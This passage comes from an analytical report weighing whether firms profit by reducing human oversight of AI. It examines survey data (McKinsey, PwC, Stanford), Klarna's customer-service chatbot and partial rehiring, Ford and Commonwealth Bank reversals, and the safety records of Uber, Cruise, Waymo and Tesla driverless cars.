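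The companies that have reorganized are a better test. In McKinsey's survey, 92 respondents were "high performers", meaning they credited AI with at least 5% of their company's profit and called its value significant. Nearly three quarters of them said their company had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the other 1,429. That works out to about 16% high performers among respondents whose companies had redesigned workflows, and 2% among the rest.

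That fits the J-curve, but it also means that about five in six companies that redesigned their work had no such payoff. Redesign may usually fail, or most of these companies may still be in the dip. Researchers would have to follow the same companies for several years to find out. McKinsey has made a start, with 552 people answering its survey in both 2025 and 2026, but Tinkoff and colleagues do not report whether respondents whose companies had redesigned their work by 2025 were more likely to see profits a year later.

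Executives expect larger gains from AI than they have seen so far. Those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that AI would raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, almost five times the gain they reported for the last three, though 60% still expected no effect. These executives have been good at forecasting their own sales a year ahead, but managers have been less accurate about AI. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had.

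Even if the J-curve is right, the gains come from reorganizing, and a company can reorganize without giving up oversight. The payroll vendor could rebuild its whole release process around AI agents and still have an engineer approve any change that affects bank details.

### Did the high earners delegate more?

Forty percent of McKinsey's high performers were scaling AI agents other than coding agents, compared with 15% of other respondents. By the same calculation as before, about 15% of the respondents whose companies were scaling these agents were high performers, against 4% of the rest. High performers therefore differ from other companies more in whether they redesigned their work than in whether they scaled agents.

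Scaling agents is also a loose measure of autonomy. McKinsey defined agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps by themselves, but such systems can still wait for a person to approve the result. High performers were more likely to have decided when AI output needs human validation, and much more likely to be working to prevent unauthorized or unintended actions by AI. Deciding which output needs validation also means deciding which doesn't, so these companies may check less than others overall. They are more like the payroll vendor that keeps spot checks on risky changes than the one that drops review altogether.

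The link to profit is uncertain. Respondents estimated AI's share of profit themselves, and an executive who has spent heavily on agents has a motive to report that they paid off. High performers also spent more on AI and had more committed leaders. A profitable company can more easily afford that spending, so some of the profit may have come before it.

The accounting and consulting firm PwC asked 1,217 senior executives more directly about human involvement. In its *AI performance study* (2026), PwC reports that the companies with the best financial results from AI were 2.8 times as likely as others to have increased the number of decisions made without human intervention. This is the clearest sign in any of these surveys that firms that give AI more autonomy do better. But the number of such decisions can also rise because a company uses AI more widely. A company that expands AI from one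 department to ten will probably have more decisions that nobody reviews, even if it has not loosened any checks. PwC's leading companies were also twice as likely to have redesigned their workflows and, according to ITPro's *Just 20% of companies are lapping up 75% of AI's financial gains*, 1.7 times as likely to have a framework for responsible AI. PwC has not shown how much of their success came from delegating more decisions rather than from the other things they did.

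The most direct comparison comes from Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab. *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) sorts 51 company AI projects by type of human oversight. According to The People Space's *What 51 real AI deployments reveal about where value actually comes from*, the median productivity gain was 71% when AI handled more than 80% of the work alone and people reviewed only the exceptions, compared with 30% when a person had to approve every output.

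The researchers chose only successful projects for their sample of 51. As an invented example of how this could mislead, suppose ten companies let AI work alone except on unusual cases. Three gain 71% and seven abandon the project with no gain, for an average of 21%. Ten other companies require a person to approve every output. Eight gain 30% and two gain nothing, for an average of 24%. The companies that require approval do slightly better on average, but a study of only the successful projects would show a 71% gain for the companies that let AI work alone and 30% for the others. The true failure rates could favor either approach.

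The kind of work also differed between the groups. According to a DEV Community summary of the study, the researchers think this may explain part of the gap. In the hospital projects, for example, doctors approved every note the AI wrote because the notes are legal records. Companies may have let AI work alone mainly on tasks that were easy to automate and where mistakes did little harm, so a hospital that dropped the doctors' approval could not count on a gain of 71%.

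## Companies that replaced staff with AI and hired again

Klarna, a Swedish bank best known for letting shoppers buy now and pay later, is the subject of two opposite stories about AI, and neither fits its accounts or the news coverage since 2024 well. In one, Klarna replaced its customer service agents with a chatbot, regretted it and hired people again. In the other, which its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, tells investors, AI helped Klarna double its revenue with half the staff. Klarna's more cautious rivals would have reason to copy it quickly if the second story were right, but not if the first were.

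### Klarna's AI assistant

In February 2024, Klarna (2024) announced that its AI assistant, which runs on OpenAI's technology, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said this was equal to the work of 700 full-time agents and expected it to add $40 million to profit that year. It also claimed that customers were as satisfied as they were with human agents, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries and resolved their problems in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before.

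At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would take about 420,000 hours, or a month's work for roughly 2,600 people, well above Klarna's figure of 700 agents. Klarna must have assumed that human agents handle several chats at once, or that many of the assistant's conversations would have taken a person very little time. If the assistant got mostly easy questions, the drop from 11 minutes to 2 is weaker evidence that it works faster than people. Repeat inquiries may have fallen because the answers were better or because customers gave up.

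An outside test suggests that the questions Klarna's assistant handled were easy. The technology writer Gergely Orosz tried it in 2024 and found that it recited Klarna's help documents accurately, then quickly passed him to a person. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that he called it a filter for reaching customer support. The assistant answered customers directly, so it had real autonomy, but Klarna had kept people for the questions it couldn't answer.

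In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost when organizing its customer service, which led to "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a human. At that point the recruitment drive consisted of two freelance agents in a pilot that lets people choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden. Siemiatkowski compared the pilot to Uber. Ivanova also reports that Klarna still wasn't replacing employees who left, and that a spokesperson called the company "very much still AI-first".

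Rehiring of human agents has remained limited. *'AI rebounding'* (Hong, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Klarna had begun directly hiring what it called a "small number" of highly skilled agents for complex and sensitive cases. Klarna may have needed more help than that suggests. Briefly's *Klarna is reassigning engineers and marketers to customer support* cites three unnamed employees who said the company moved staff from other jobs into customer support shortly before its shares began trading in September 2025.

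Going by its own figures, Klarna did not take work away from the assistant. In November 2025, Klarna (2025) told investors that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time employees and had saved $60 million. That was 22% more work than in early 2024. But the value of purchases made through Klarna had grown by 23% in the past year alone, according to Observer's *Klarna’s First Public Earnings Report* (2025), so the assistant may have been handling a similar share of a larger number of questions.

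The most important detail for the question of a race to the bottom is that Klarna partly reversed its replacement of staff but appears to have left the AI's autonomy unchanged. It made people easier to reach, but nothing in these accounts suggests that it started checking the assistant's answers before customers saw them.

### How much the assistant saved

Klarna published several years of costs and staff numbers when it prepared to go public. Banking Dive reports the staff numbers, and Fintech Takes reports the costs.

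| Year | Full-time employees at year end | Customer service and operations costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5,527 | $287 million |
| 2023 | 4,352 | $240 million |
| 2024 | 3,422 | $203 million |

Klarna's costs fell by $47 million in 2023, before the assistant existed, and by $37 million in 2024, the assistant's first year. Fintech Takes concludes that generative AI may have contributed less than Klarna's claims suggest. That is plausible, but the assistant could still have saved the full $40 million. Klarna's business was growing, so its service costs might have risen in 2024 without the assistant, and the 2023 cuts may not have been repeatable. However, Klarna also sold its online checkout business in 2024, which may have lowered service costs regardless of AI.

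Klarna's customer service costs have since begun to rise again. Its *Unaudited Interim Condensed Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) report $112 million for customer service and operations in the first half of 2026, 10% more than a year earlier. Revenue, excluding gains from loan sales, grew 27%. The gap was narrower in the second quarter, when these costs grew 14% and revenue grew 18%. Klarna was still spending less on service per dollar of revenue than a year earlier, which would be unlikely if the assistant had failed.

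### Why revenue per employee misleads

Klarna prefers to measure its success with AI by revenue per employee, which reached $1.1 million in its November 2025 results and $1.24 million in its February 2026 results (Klarna, 2026). In February, the company also said that its revenue had grown by 104% since late 2022 while its headcount had fallen by 49%.

The assistant's 853 jobs have little to do with that fall in headcount. Klarna outsources customer service (Hogg, 2024, *Klarna has 1,800 employees it hopes AI will render obsolete*), so most of the agents whose work the assistant took over would have been employed by other companies. Klarna still uses outsourced agents. Its *Annual Report 2025* describes its outsourced customer service providers as "strategic for Klarna's operations", and Klarna meets their managers weekly to review performance.

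Outsourcing can raise revenue per employee without making anyone more productive. Suppose the payroll vendor has 100 employees and $10 million in revenue, or $100,000 per employee. If it moves its twenty help-desk agents to a contractor, revenue per employee rises to $125,000, though the same people are answering the same calls. Klarna was already outsourcing customer service before it launched the assistant, so a move like this probably doesn't explain the rise in its revenue per employee. But the measure still leaves out much of the human work Klarna depends on.

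Klarna's own headcount shrank because it stopped hiring. Siemiatkowski told a podcast in early 2026 that about a fifth of its employees leave each year and that Klarna mostly doesn't replace them. In its filing, the company attributed the reduction to a decision to cut headcount and use AI. AI probably made it easier to manage without the people who left. Hogg offers other reasons for the rising revenue per employee, including falling interest rates and cuts at many technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic.

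The timing also suggests that AI was not the only cause. Munis (2026), in *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei*, writes that Klarna had more than 7,000 employees in 2022, while Klarna's filing gives 5,527 at the end of that year. If both figures are right, Klarna lost about 1,500 employees during 2022, and ChatGPT only came out on November 30. Another 1,175 had left by the end of 2023, when Klarna was experimenting with ChatGPT but hadn't yet launched its assistant.

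Klarna's revenue doubled, so its revenue per employee would have doubled even if it had kept every employee it had in late 2022. Much of that growth came from new markets and products. For example, US revenue grew by 51% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, helped by longer-term loans that many more shops had started to offer. Using AI to answer customers' questions may have helped a little, but most of the growth would probably have happened anyway.

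### Where the savings went

Klarna gave much of the money it saved on staff to those who stayed. Fortune (2024) reported in December that Siemiatkowski had won employees over to AI by promising them a share of the gains through faster pay rises. On the November 2025 call, Klarna said that headcount had fallen by about 47% and that average compensation had risen from $126,000 to $232,000. Together, these figures suggest that total staff costs fell by only about 2%. Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half* reports that average pay rose by less, nearly 60%, which would mean costs fell by about 16%. Part of the rise may also come from lower-paid people leaving, which raises the average without anyone being paid more.

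Klarna was still handling about twice the revenue without spending more on staff, a considerable achievement. But money paid to employees can't also fund lower prices or higher profits, so Klarna's cuts would put less pressure on a rival than you would expect from the fall in headcount.

Siemiatkowski also told investors that Klarna had kept operating costs flat while revenue grew by 108%. He was referring to adjusted operating costs, which had risen by 2% since 2022, according to Klarna (2025). In the second quarter of 2026, 59% of Klarna's expenses went on processing payments, funding loans and covering expected bad debts, which a chatbot does little to reduce. The rest, which included technology, marketing, customer service and administration, was 16% higher than a year earlier. Exchange rates may explain part of the increase, because Klarna reports in dollars but pays many of its staff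 in European currencies.

Klarna's profits have been thin or negative throughout. It made $21 million in 2024, but only because of a $171 million gain, mostly from selling its checkout business. It lost $95 million in the third quarter of 2025. In the same quarter of 2026 it lost $65 million, and its revenue growth had slowed to 12% (Klarna, 2026). These losses are weak evidence against its use of AI, because a growing lender can report a loss on loans that later turn out to be profitable. Klarna has to set money aside for possible losses as soon as it makes a loan, while the income arrives over months.

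Klarna's share price is also a poor test of AI, because investors had other worries, including bad debts and slowing growth. *Klarna-Aktie* (2026) reports that the shares had fallen about 59% from their flotation by February 2026, and that by November they were at $13.63, against an offer price of $40. They fell 21% in one day in August, after Klarna cut its forecast for the year.

### Klarna and Affirm

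Comparing Klarna with a rival removes some of these problems, because interest rates and shoppers' habits affect both companies. On the November 2025 call, Siemiatkowski said that Klarna's US revenue was growing far faster than its local competitor's. He presumably meant Affirm, the largest American company that specializes in buy now, pay later.

Over a longer period, Affirm grew faster than Klarna. Its revenue rose 158%, from about $362 million in the third quarter of 2022 to about $933 million in the third quarter of 2025, while Klarna's rose 108%. In that last quarter, the two companies had nearly the same revenue, but Affirm made a profit of about $81 million and Klarna lost $95 million. Affirm had a little over 2,000 employees, so its revenue per employee was also higher.

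Affirm had also dismissed about a fifth of its employees, in February 2023. Its chief executive, Max Levchin, said at the time that it had hired too quickly. Revenue per employee rose sharply after the cuts at both companies, which are in the same business, but only one of them credited AI.

The comparison doesn't show that a more cautious use of AI works better, because Affirm uses AI as well, and how much its systems do before a person checks them is not public. Affirm also earns most of its revenue in the United States, where the market has grown quickly, whereas Klarna started the period with a large, mature business in Europe. The comparison does show that a rival could achieve results like Klarna's with much less emphasis on replacing people, so Klarna's results alone don't establish that automation produced them.

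### Commonwealth Bank and Ford

Klarna took more than a year to change course, while Commonwealth Bank of Australia did so within weeks. In 2025 the Australian bank introduced a voice bot to answer customers' calls and announced that it would cut 45 jobs. The bank believed the bot had reduced the number of calls its staff had to take, but the union disputed its figures, and the bank reversed the cut.

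The reversal shows that the bank decided to cut jobs before it could defend its own measure of how much work was left, but it is poor evidence of how well the bot worked. A software firm would have made the same mistake in early 2025 if it had trusted its developers' estimates of the time AI saved them. A union was able to challenge the bank's numbers. At a company without one, the remaining staff might have struggled with the extra calls for months before any manager noticed. The cut involved only 45 jobs at a bank that employs tens of thousands of people, so neither it nor its reversal could have changed the bank's position against its rivals.

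Ford's case is closer to the question of oversight, because it concerns people who check the quality of cars. Hong reports that the company hired and promoted 350 experienced engineers in June 2026 after its AI quality-control tools failed to perform as expected. Some were veterans whom Ford had brought back. Ford kept the tools and credits them with some of its improvement in quality, but said they needed to be combined with deep technical expertise.

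Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in the market research firm J.D. Power's 2026 study of initial quality, and the company gave its veteran engineers part of the credit. This explanation is plausible, but it comes only from Ford, which may prefer it because it is more flattering than saying the earlier cars were bad. The study asks owners about problems in the first 90 days, so it reflects cars built some months earlier. Any engineers who joined in June would have arrived too late to affect most of those cars, though those who started earlier could have made a difference.

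If Ford is right, its engineers were catching or preventing faults that the AI missed, and quality fell when the company relied on the tools without them. Carmakers pay for warranty repairs and recalls, so Ford bears a large share of the harm in the formula for a firm's edge and has good reason to restore checks that work.

### Surveys of regret and rehiring

Several surveys suggest that such reversals are common. Most come from companies that benefit when employers worry about having cut too deeply.

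| Sponsor | What it sells | Who answered | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orgvue, 2025 | Workforce-planning software | More than 1,000 business leaders | 39% had made staff redundant because of AI, and 55% of those said they had made wrong decisions about it |
| Robert Half, July 2026 | Recruitment services | US hiring managers | 32% of those whose organizations had cut jobs because of AI later reinstated the same or similar jobs |
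| SHL, June and July 2026 | Tests of job candidates and staff | US and British workers | 16% said an employer had replaced them with AI and then asked them back |

SHL's result is hard to believe. Hong reports that the figure for American respondents alone was 19.1%. If that held for all of the roughly 160 million US workers, about 30 million would have lost a job to AI and received an offer to return. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 176,000 announced job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025 and the first ten months of 2026. Such a count omits many cuts, but it would have to omit more than 99% of them to be consistent with SHL's figure. SHL's respondents may have been unusual, or some may have counted any change to their duties as replacement.

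SHL also sells assessments of the human abilities that jobs require, and one of its executives blamed the reversals on companies that automate a job before making such an assessment.

Robert Half's survey is more useful because it covered only organizations that had cut jobs because of AI. About two thirds had not reinstated those jobs, although some may do so later. Among the managers who had brought jobs back, 40% said the work needed knowledge of the organization that AI could not replace, and 39% cited growing demand, which isn't a sign that AI failed. Thirty-eight percent said the work had needed more human oversight and quality control than they expected. They make up about 12% of all the managers whose organizations had cut jobs, and that figure is the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring how many firms removed too many checks.

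An earlier Robert Half report, based on 2,000 hiring managers, gave a similar rehiring rate of about 29%, according to TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026). The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both surveys come from the same staffing company, so the second would repeat any bias in the first. TechSpot also cites data on 2.4 million workers at 142 companies, which show a steady rise in rehiring of former employees. These data don't depend on managers' memories, but they can't show how much of the rise is due to AI, because people return to old employers for many reasons.

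Orgvue's finding is about regret, which is different from losing money. An executive might regret dismissing a good analyst even though the company saved more than it lost. Executives whose decisions lost money may also not report regret, since they have reasons not to admit a mistake, even in a survey.

Two forecasts add to the impression that many companies are reversing their AI layoffs, though neither measures actual rehiring. In February 2026, Gartner predicted that half of the companies that had cut customer service jobs because of AI would refill them under new job titles by 2027. In late 2025, the research firm Forrester predicted that employers would quietly reverse about half of the layoffs they attributed to AI. Forrester also expected many of them to rehire in countries with lower wages. A company that dismisses 100 people, finds that AI can't do their jobs and hires 100 others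 abroad at half the pay still cuts its costs, even though it was wrong about AI.

None of these figures shows whether companies that cut more staff earned more. One obstacle is that few companies have made large cuts. Gartner surveyed 321 leaders of customer service departments in October 2025, and only 20%, or about 64, had reduced their headcount while adopting AI. Even with these companies' accounts, Gartner would struggle to separate the effect of deeper cuts from that of other differences between them. Companies in trouble also tend to cut the deepest, so a simple comparison could make cuts look harmful even if they had helped. Klarna and Affirm are only two cases, but their results give no sign that the company that relied more on AI to shrink its staff earned more as a result.

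### What a cheap retreat implies

A company that replaces staff with AI is taking a gamble that it can partly undo. Let *q* be the chance that the replacement works, *W* the gain if it does and *K* the net loss if the company has to hire people again. The gamble is worth taking if

$$qW > (1-q)K, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{K}{W+K}$$

Suppose the payroll vendor could gain $600,000 in a year by replacing ten help-desk agents with a bot. If the bot fails, the vendor hires people again after six months. By then it has saved $300,000 in wages, but recruitment, higher pay and client refunds cost it $450,000, for a net loss of $150,000. The vendor should try the bot if its chance of working is above 20%. If failure also drove away enough clients to raise the net loss to $2.4 million, that chance would have to be above 80%.

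Klarna's return to human agents probably cost it little. It had shrunk by not hiring, so it had no mass layoffs to reverse, and it could use outside service companies and freelancers when it wanted more people. If bringing back human agents caused the whole $10 million rise in its service costs in the first half of 2026, that would be $20 million a year, a third of the $60 million Klarna says its AI assistant saves, assuming that saving is also yearly. The true cost is probably smaller, since a growing business needs more customer service anyway.

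Other companies will find it harder to rehire staff. In SHL's survey, 51% of the people whose employers wanted them back asked for a substantial pay rise, and 42% wanted written guarantees of job security. Even if SHL exaggerates how many people employers wanted back, these demands seem reasonable. The people a company needs may also have retired or joined a competitor. Ford could still find engineers who had spent decades designing cars, but a company that automates for ten years and trains no successors may have nobody to rehire.

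In customer service, therefore, a firm loses little if a bold move fails, and a manager has good reason to try replacing staff even if the attempt will probably fail. Cautious rivals could instead watch Klarna's experiment, learn that customers wanted an easy way to reach a person, and then buy similar AI from OpenAI or one of its competitors. A firm that waits loses a year or two of savings but gains the latecomer's advantage that Askell and colleagues describe. That advantage disappears if the first firm permanently wins over the latecomer's customers, which Klarna doesn't seem to have done through its chatbot.

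A company can also reverse its decision without much harm only if it notices the failure in time. Klarna's customers could see that they were getting poor answers, and Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a market to correct such a visible problem. The market did correct it, but took about fifteen months. Air Canada learned of one of its chatbot's mistakes when a customer relied on a refund policy the bot had invented. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what the bot did, but had to pay the customer $880, as Ivanova recounts. A company can afford thousands of errors of that size and still change its mind. But if the payroll vendor stops reviewing its code and leaks its clients' bank details to thieves, rehiring all its reviewers the next day won't get the details back.

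## Driverless cars: Waymo, Cruise, Uber and Tesla

Driverless cars are the main evidence Narayanan and Kapoor offer that safer companies win in the market. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare four companies. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, expanded conservatively, has the best safety record and leads the market. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise was more aggressive and was about to close when they wrote the essay in April 2025. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and Uber sold it. Tesla has also been aggressive, and they leave open how much this will hurt the company. They write, "We think that these correlations are causal."

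An aggressive driverless-car company might let its cars drive with less human supervision, put more cars on the road sooner, or tell regulators less about what goes wrong. A company can do any one of these without the others. Waymo carries passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel, so low autonomy can't explain its success.

### Uber

On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the federal National Transportation Safety Board, the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognized her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking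 to the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. The operator looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, and its managers seldom watched the videos of operators. The unit had also turned off the car's factory-fitted automatic braking in self-driving mode, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In simulations, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

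Fortune (2019) reported that less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each test car from two to one, while other companies, including Cruise, used two. Uber saved little by removing the second operator. It employed 254 operators in Tempe, and if each cost $50,000 a year (an assumed figure), doubling their number would have cost about $13 million a year, in a unit that was burning about $500 million a year by 2020. A second operator might not have prevented the crash, but would probably have noticed that the first was watching a television show.

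A year after the fatal crash, large investors still thought Uber's self-driving unit had a future. In 2019, SoftBank, Toyota and Denso paid $1 billion for about 14% of it. Uber sold the unit to the startup Aurora in December 2020 at a valuation of $4 billion, down from $7.25 billion the year before, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020). *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020) lists the death among several troubles, including a lawsuit from Waymo, delays across the industry, and pressure from investors to reconsider the expense. Narayanan and Kapoor claim only that safety was a factor in the unit's failure, which seems fair, but the evidence doesn't show that it was the main one.

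Uber also kept a place in the market without building its own cars. Herger (2026) notes in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* that riders in Austin and Atlanta can book Waymo's cars through Uber's app.

### Cruise

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

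Cruise and the state disagree about what Cruise showed officials the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles wrote in its suspension order that Cruise had played a video that ended at the first stop and had not mentioned the dragging (California DMV, 2023). The department learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise later published an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that it and General Motors had hired (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings with officials. They concluded that Cruise had meant to play the full video and let officials ask about it, but that internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. They couldn't establish which video the department had seen.

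The lawyers found no proof that Cruise had intended to deceive anyone in those meetings. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted giving the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) a false report to influence its investigation. The company agreed to pay $500,000, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). The admission concerns a written report, not the meetings, so it doesn't contradict the lawyers' finding, but it makes their charitable account harder to accept.

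On October 24, 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, with no end date. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives both the cars' performance and misrepresented safety information as grounds. Cruise kept its permit to test cars with a safety driver, so the suspension reduced the cars' autonomy without stopping their development. Cruise then halted its fleet nationwide. CBT News reports that its co-founders and nine other leaders left and that it laid off 24% of its workforce. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money the robotaxis would need.

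A regulator's power to take cars off the road did far more damage to Cruise than fines or lost customers. The department acted 22 days after the crash, too soon for a gradual loss of riders to matter, and the injured woman was a passerby, not a rider. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise faced a possible fine of $1.5 million over the alleged cover-up and had offered to pay $75,000. Even the maximum, added to the criminal fine, would have totaled only $2 million.

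California's Public Utilities Commission had allowed Cruise to expand without limit. San Francisco had asked the commission to make driverless cars meet safety requirements before authorizing their expansion, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). On the day of the suspension, the city was still asking the commission to reverse its approval.

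### Waymo

Waymo grew out of a project that Google started in 2009, and it still opens new cities in stages. In September 2026, it began serving the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought the service to 14 cities. It gradually let in people from a list of tens of thousands who had signed up (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

Waymo has since sped up. Its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. Bloomberg's estimates, cited by Herger, total more than 3,600 cars in Waymo's ten largest areas. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that the company added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week in October 2026.

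This growth shows that Waymo has customers but not that it makes money. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave a record of more than 1.5 million rides in California in September, according to state data, but that its cars now drive nearly half of their miles there without a passenger. So far, Waymo clearly leads its rivals only in market share.

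Waymo publishes crash figures for its driverless miles and, by its own comparison, reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The figures are more informative about injuries than deaths because deaths are rare. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 80 million miles, so a driverless fleet with the same rate would be involved in only two or three deaths in 200 million miles. If a fleet had none over that distance, the reason could be safer driving or chance.

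Waymo also hasn't fixed every fault it knows about. Its cars have repeatedly passed school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. After NHTSA began to investigate, Waymo filed a recall in December 2025 for a software update that it said it had already finished installing. Yet most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after the update. In November 2026 the agency opened a query covering 2,895 cars to review whether the update was adequate, according to News' *US safety regulator opens probe following reports of burn injuries* (2026). Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* adds that NHTSA is also investigating a case in which a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica.

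Waymo has kept expanding during these investigations. Regulators may have been more patient with Waymo than with Cruise because Waymo filed a recall, or because a car that passes a school bus is less shocking than one that drags a woman along a street. Either way, regulators have not punished every safety problem as severely as they punished Cruise's.

### Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) drives an owner's car while the owner watches the road and stays ready to take over. It costs $99 a month in the United States. Tesla also runs robotaxis that carry passengers with nobody driving. The two products differ so much in autonomy and scale that they should be judged separately.

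In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas with the supervised system after 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights. The reports included 14 crashes, which injured 23 people, according to Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In March 2026 the agency escalated a separate investigation, covering about 3.2 million cars, into whether the system detects when glare or dust blocks its cameras' view. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report that redactions in federal records limit what the public can learn about crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems. The redactions also keep information from rivals, but not necessarily from NHTSA.

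A driver who has to supervise the car also takes much of the blame when it crashes. In October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of a California freeway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the driver said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, though investigators had not confirmed this. The highway patrol responded that driver-assistance technology doesn't relieve drivers of responsibility.

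Keeping a human in charge can therefore lower *b*, the share of the harm that the company bears. Waymo has no driver to blame and so has a stronger reason to make sure the software works. But Tesla can't shift all of the cost. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found it one third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system, and ordered it to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

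Tesla's robotaxi service has grown much more slowly than its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted. It opened in Austin in June 2025, and Musk said that year that it would be available to half the US population by the start of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026). In September 2026, it was operating in parts of Texas and Florida. Tesla doesn't disclose the size of its fleet, but NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates it at 1,000 cars. The agency was considering a petition alleging that the cars speed near schools. It had no reports of related crashes and had not yet decided whether to investigate.

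On September 3, 2026, Tesla put its first Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into service in Austin. American carmakers either certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards or ask NHTSA for an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 cars a year. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, first certified its own cars but obtained an exemption after an NHTSA inquiry. Tesla certified the Cybercab itself and sought no exemption. NHTSA opened an audit of that certification the day the cars entered service (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

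An audit doesn't mean Tesla broke the rules. If the agency accepts Tesla's reading of the standards, Tesla can build Cybercabs without a limit that constrains a more cautious rival. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, quoted in Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*, doesn't believe any reasonable interpretation would allow it.

### Tesla's sales and share price

Tesla is the hardest of the four companies to fit to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim. It has survived years of investigations, sold millions of cars and long been the world's most valuable carmaker. Safety concerns have not driven away enough customers to threaten it. Its deliveries fell in 2024 and 2025, but competitors' newer electric cars and Musk's politics are at least as likely to have caused the drop as crashes are.

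Tesla's high share price reflects what investors expect from its bold strategy and doesn't show that the strategy has worked. Investors who expect Tesla to run a huge robotaxi business will pay for that business years before it earns anything. They also take regulators seriously. Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit* reports that the shares were down 6.5% by noon on the day after the audit opened. Some of that fall may have been disappointment with the launch, which Musk didn't attend. Still, a 6.5% fall is $65 billion for every trillion dollars of market value, many thousands of times what Cruise paid in fines.

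A high share price can still give Tesla an advantage before any robotaxi makes a profit, because it lets the company raise money more cheaply than a cautious rival with a lower valuation. In this respect, Tesla is evidence against the claim that the market rewards caution. The claim is better supported so far in the robotaxi business itself, where Waymo has several times as many cars as Tesla and operates in many more cities.

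### Which kind of boldness failed

| Company | How much the car did without a person | Pace of deployment | Candor with regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Drove itself while an operator watched | 40 test cars in Tempe | No sign of concealment in the NTSB's findings |
| Cruise, 2023 | Drove with nobody at the wheel | Fast expansion in San Francisco | Did not point out the dragging, filed a false report |
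| Waymo, 2026 | Drives with nobody at the wheel | City by city, now fast | Filed a school bus recall, publishes crash figures |
| Tesla's supervised system, 2026 | Drives itself while the owner watches | Millions of cars | Redacted public crash records |
| Tesla's robotaxis, 2026 | Drive with nobody at the wheel | About 1,000 cars | Certified the Cybercab itself, fleet size undisclosed |

Waymo and Cruise both ran cars with no driver, so autonomy can't explain why Waymo grew and Cruise closed. Having a human at the wheel didn't make Uber's test car safe. Her job was to catch rare mistakes, but she stopped watching, much as reviewers who trust an AI too much stop checking its answers. She had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode before the crash.

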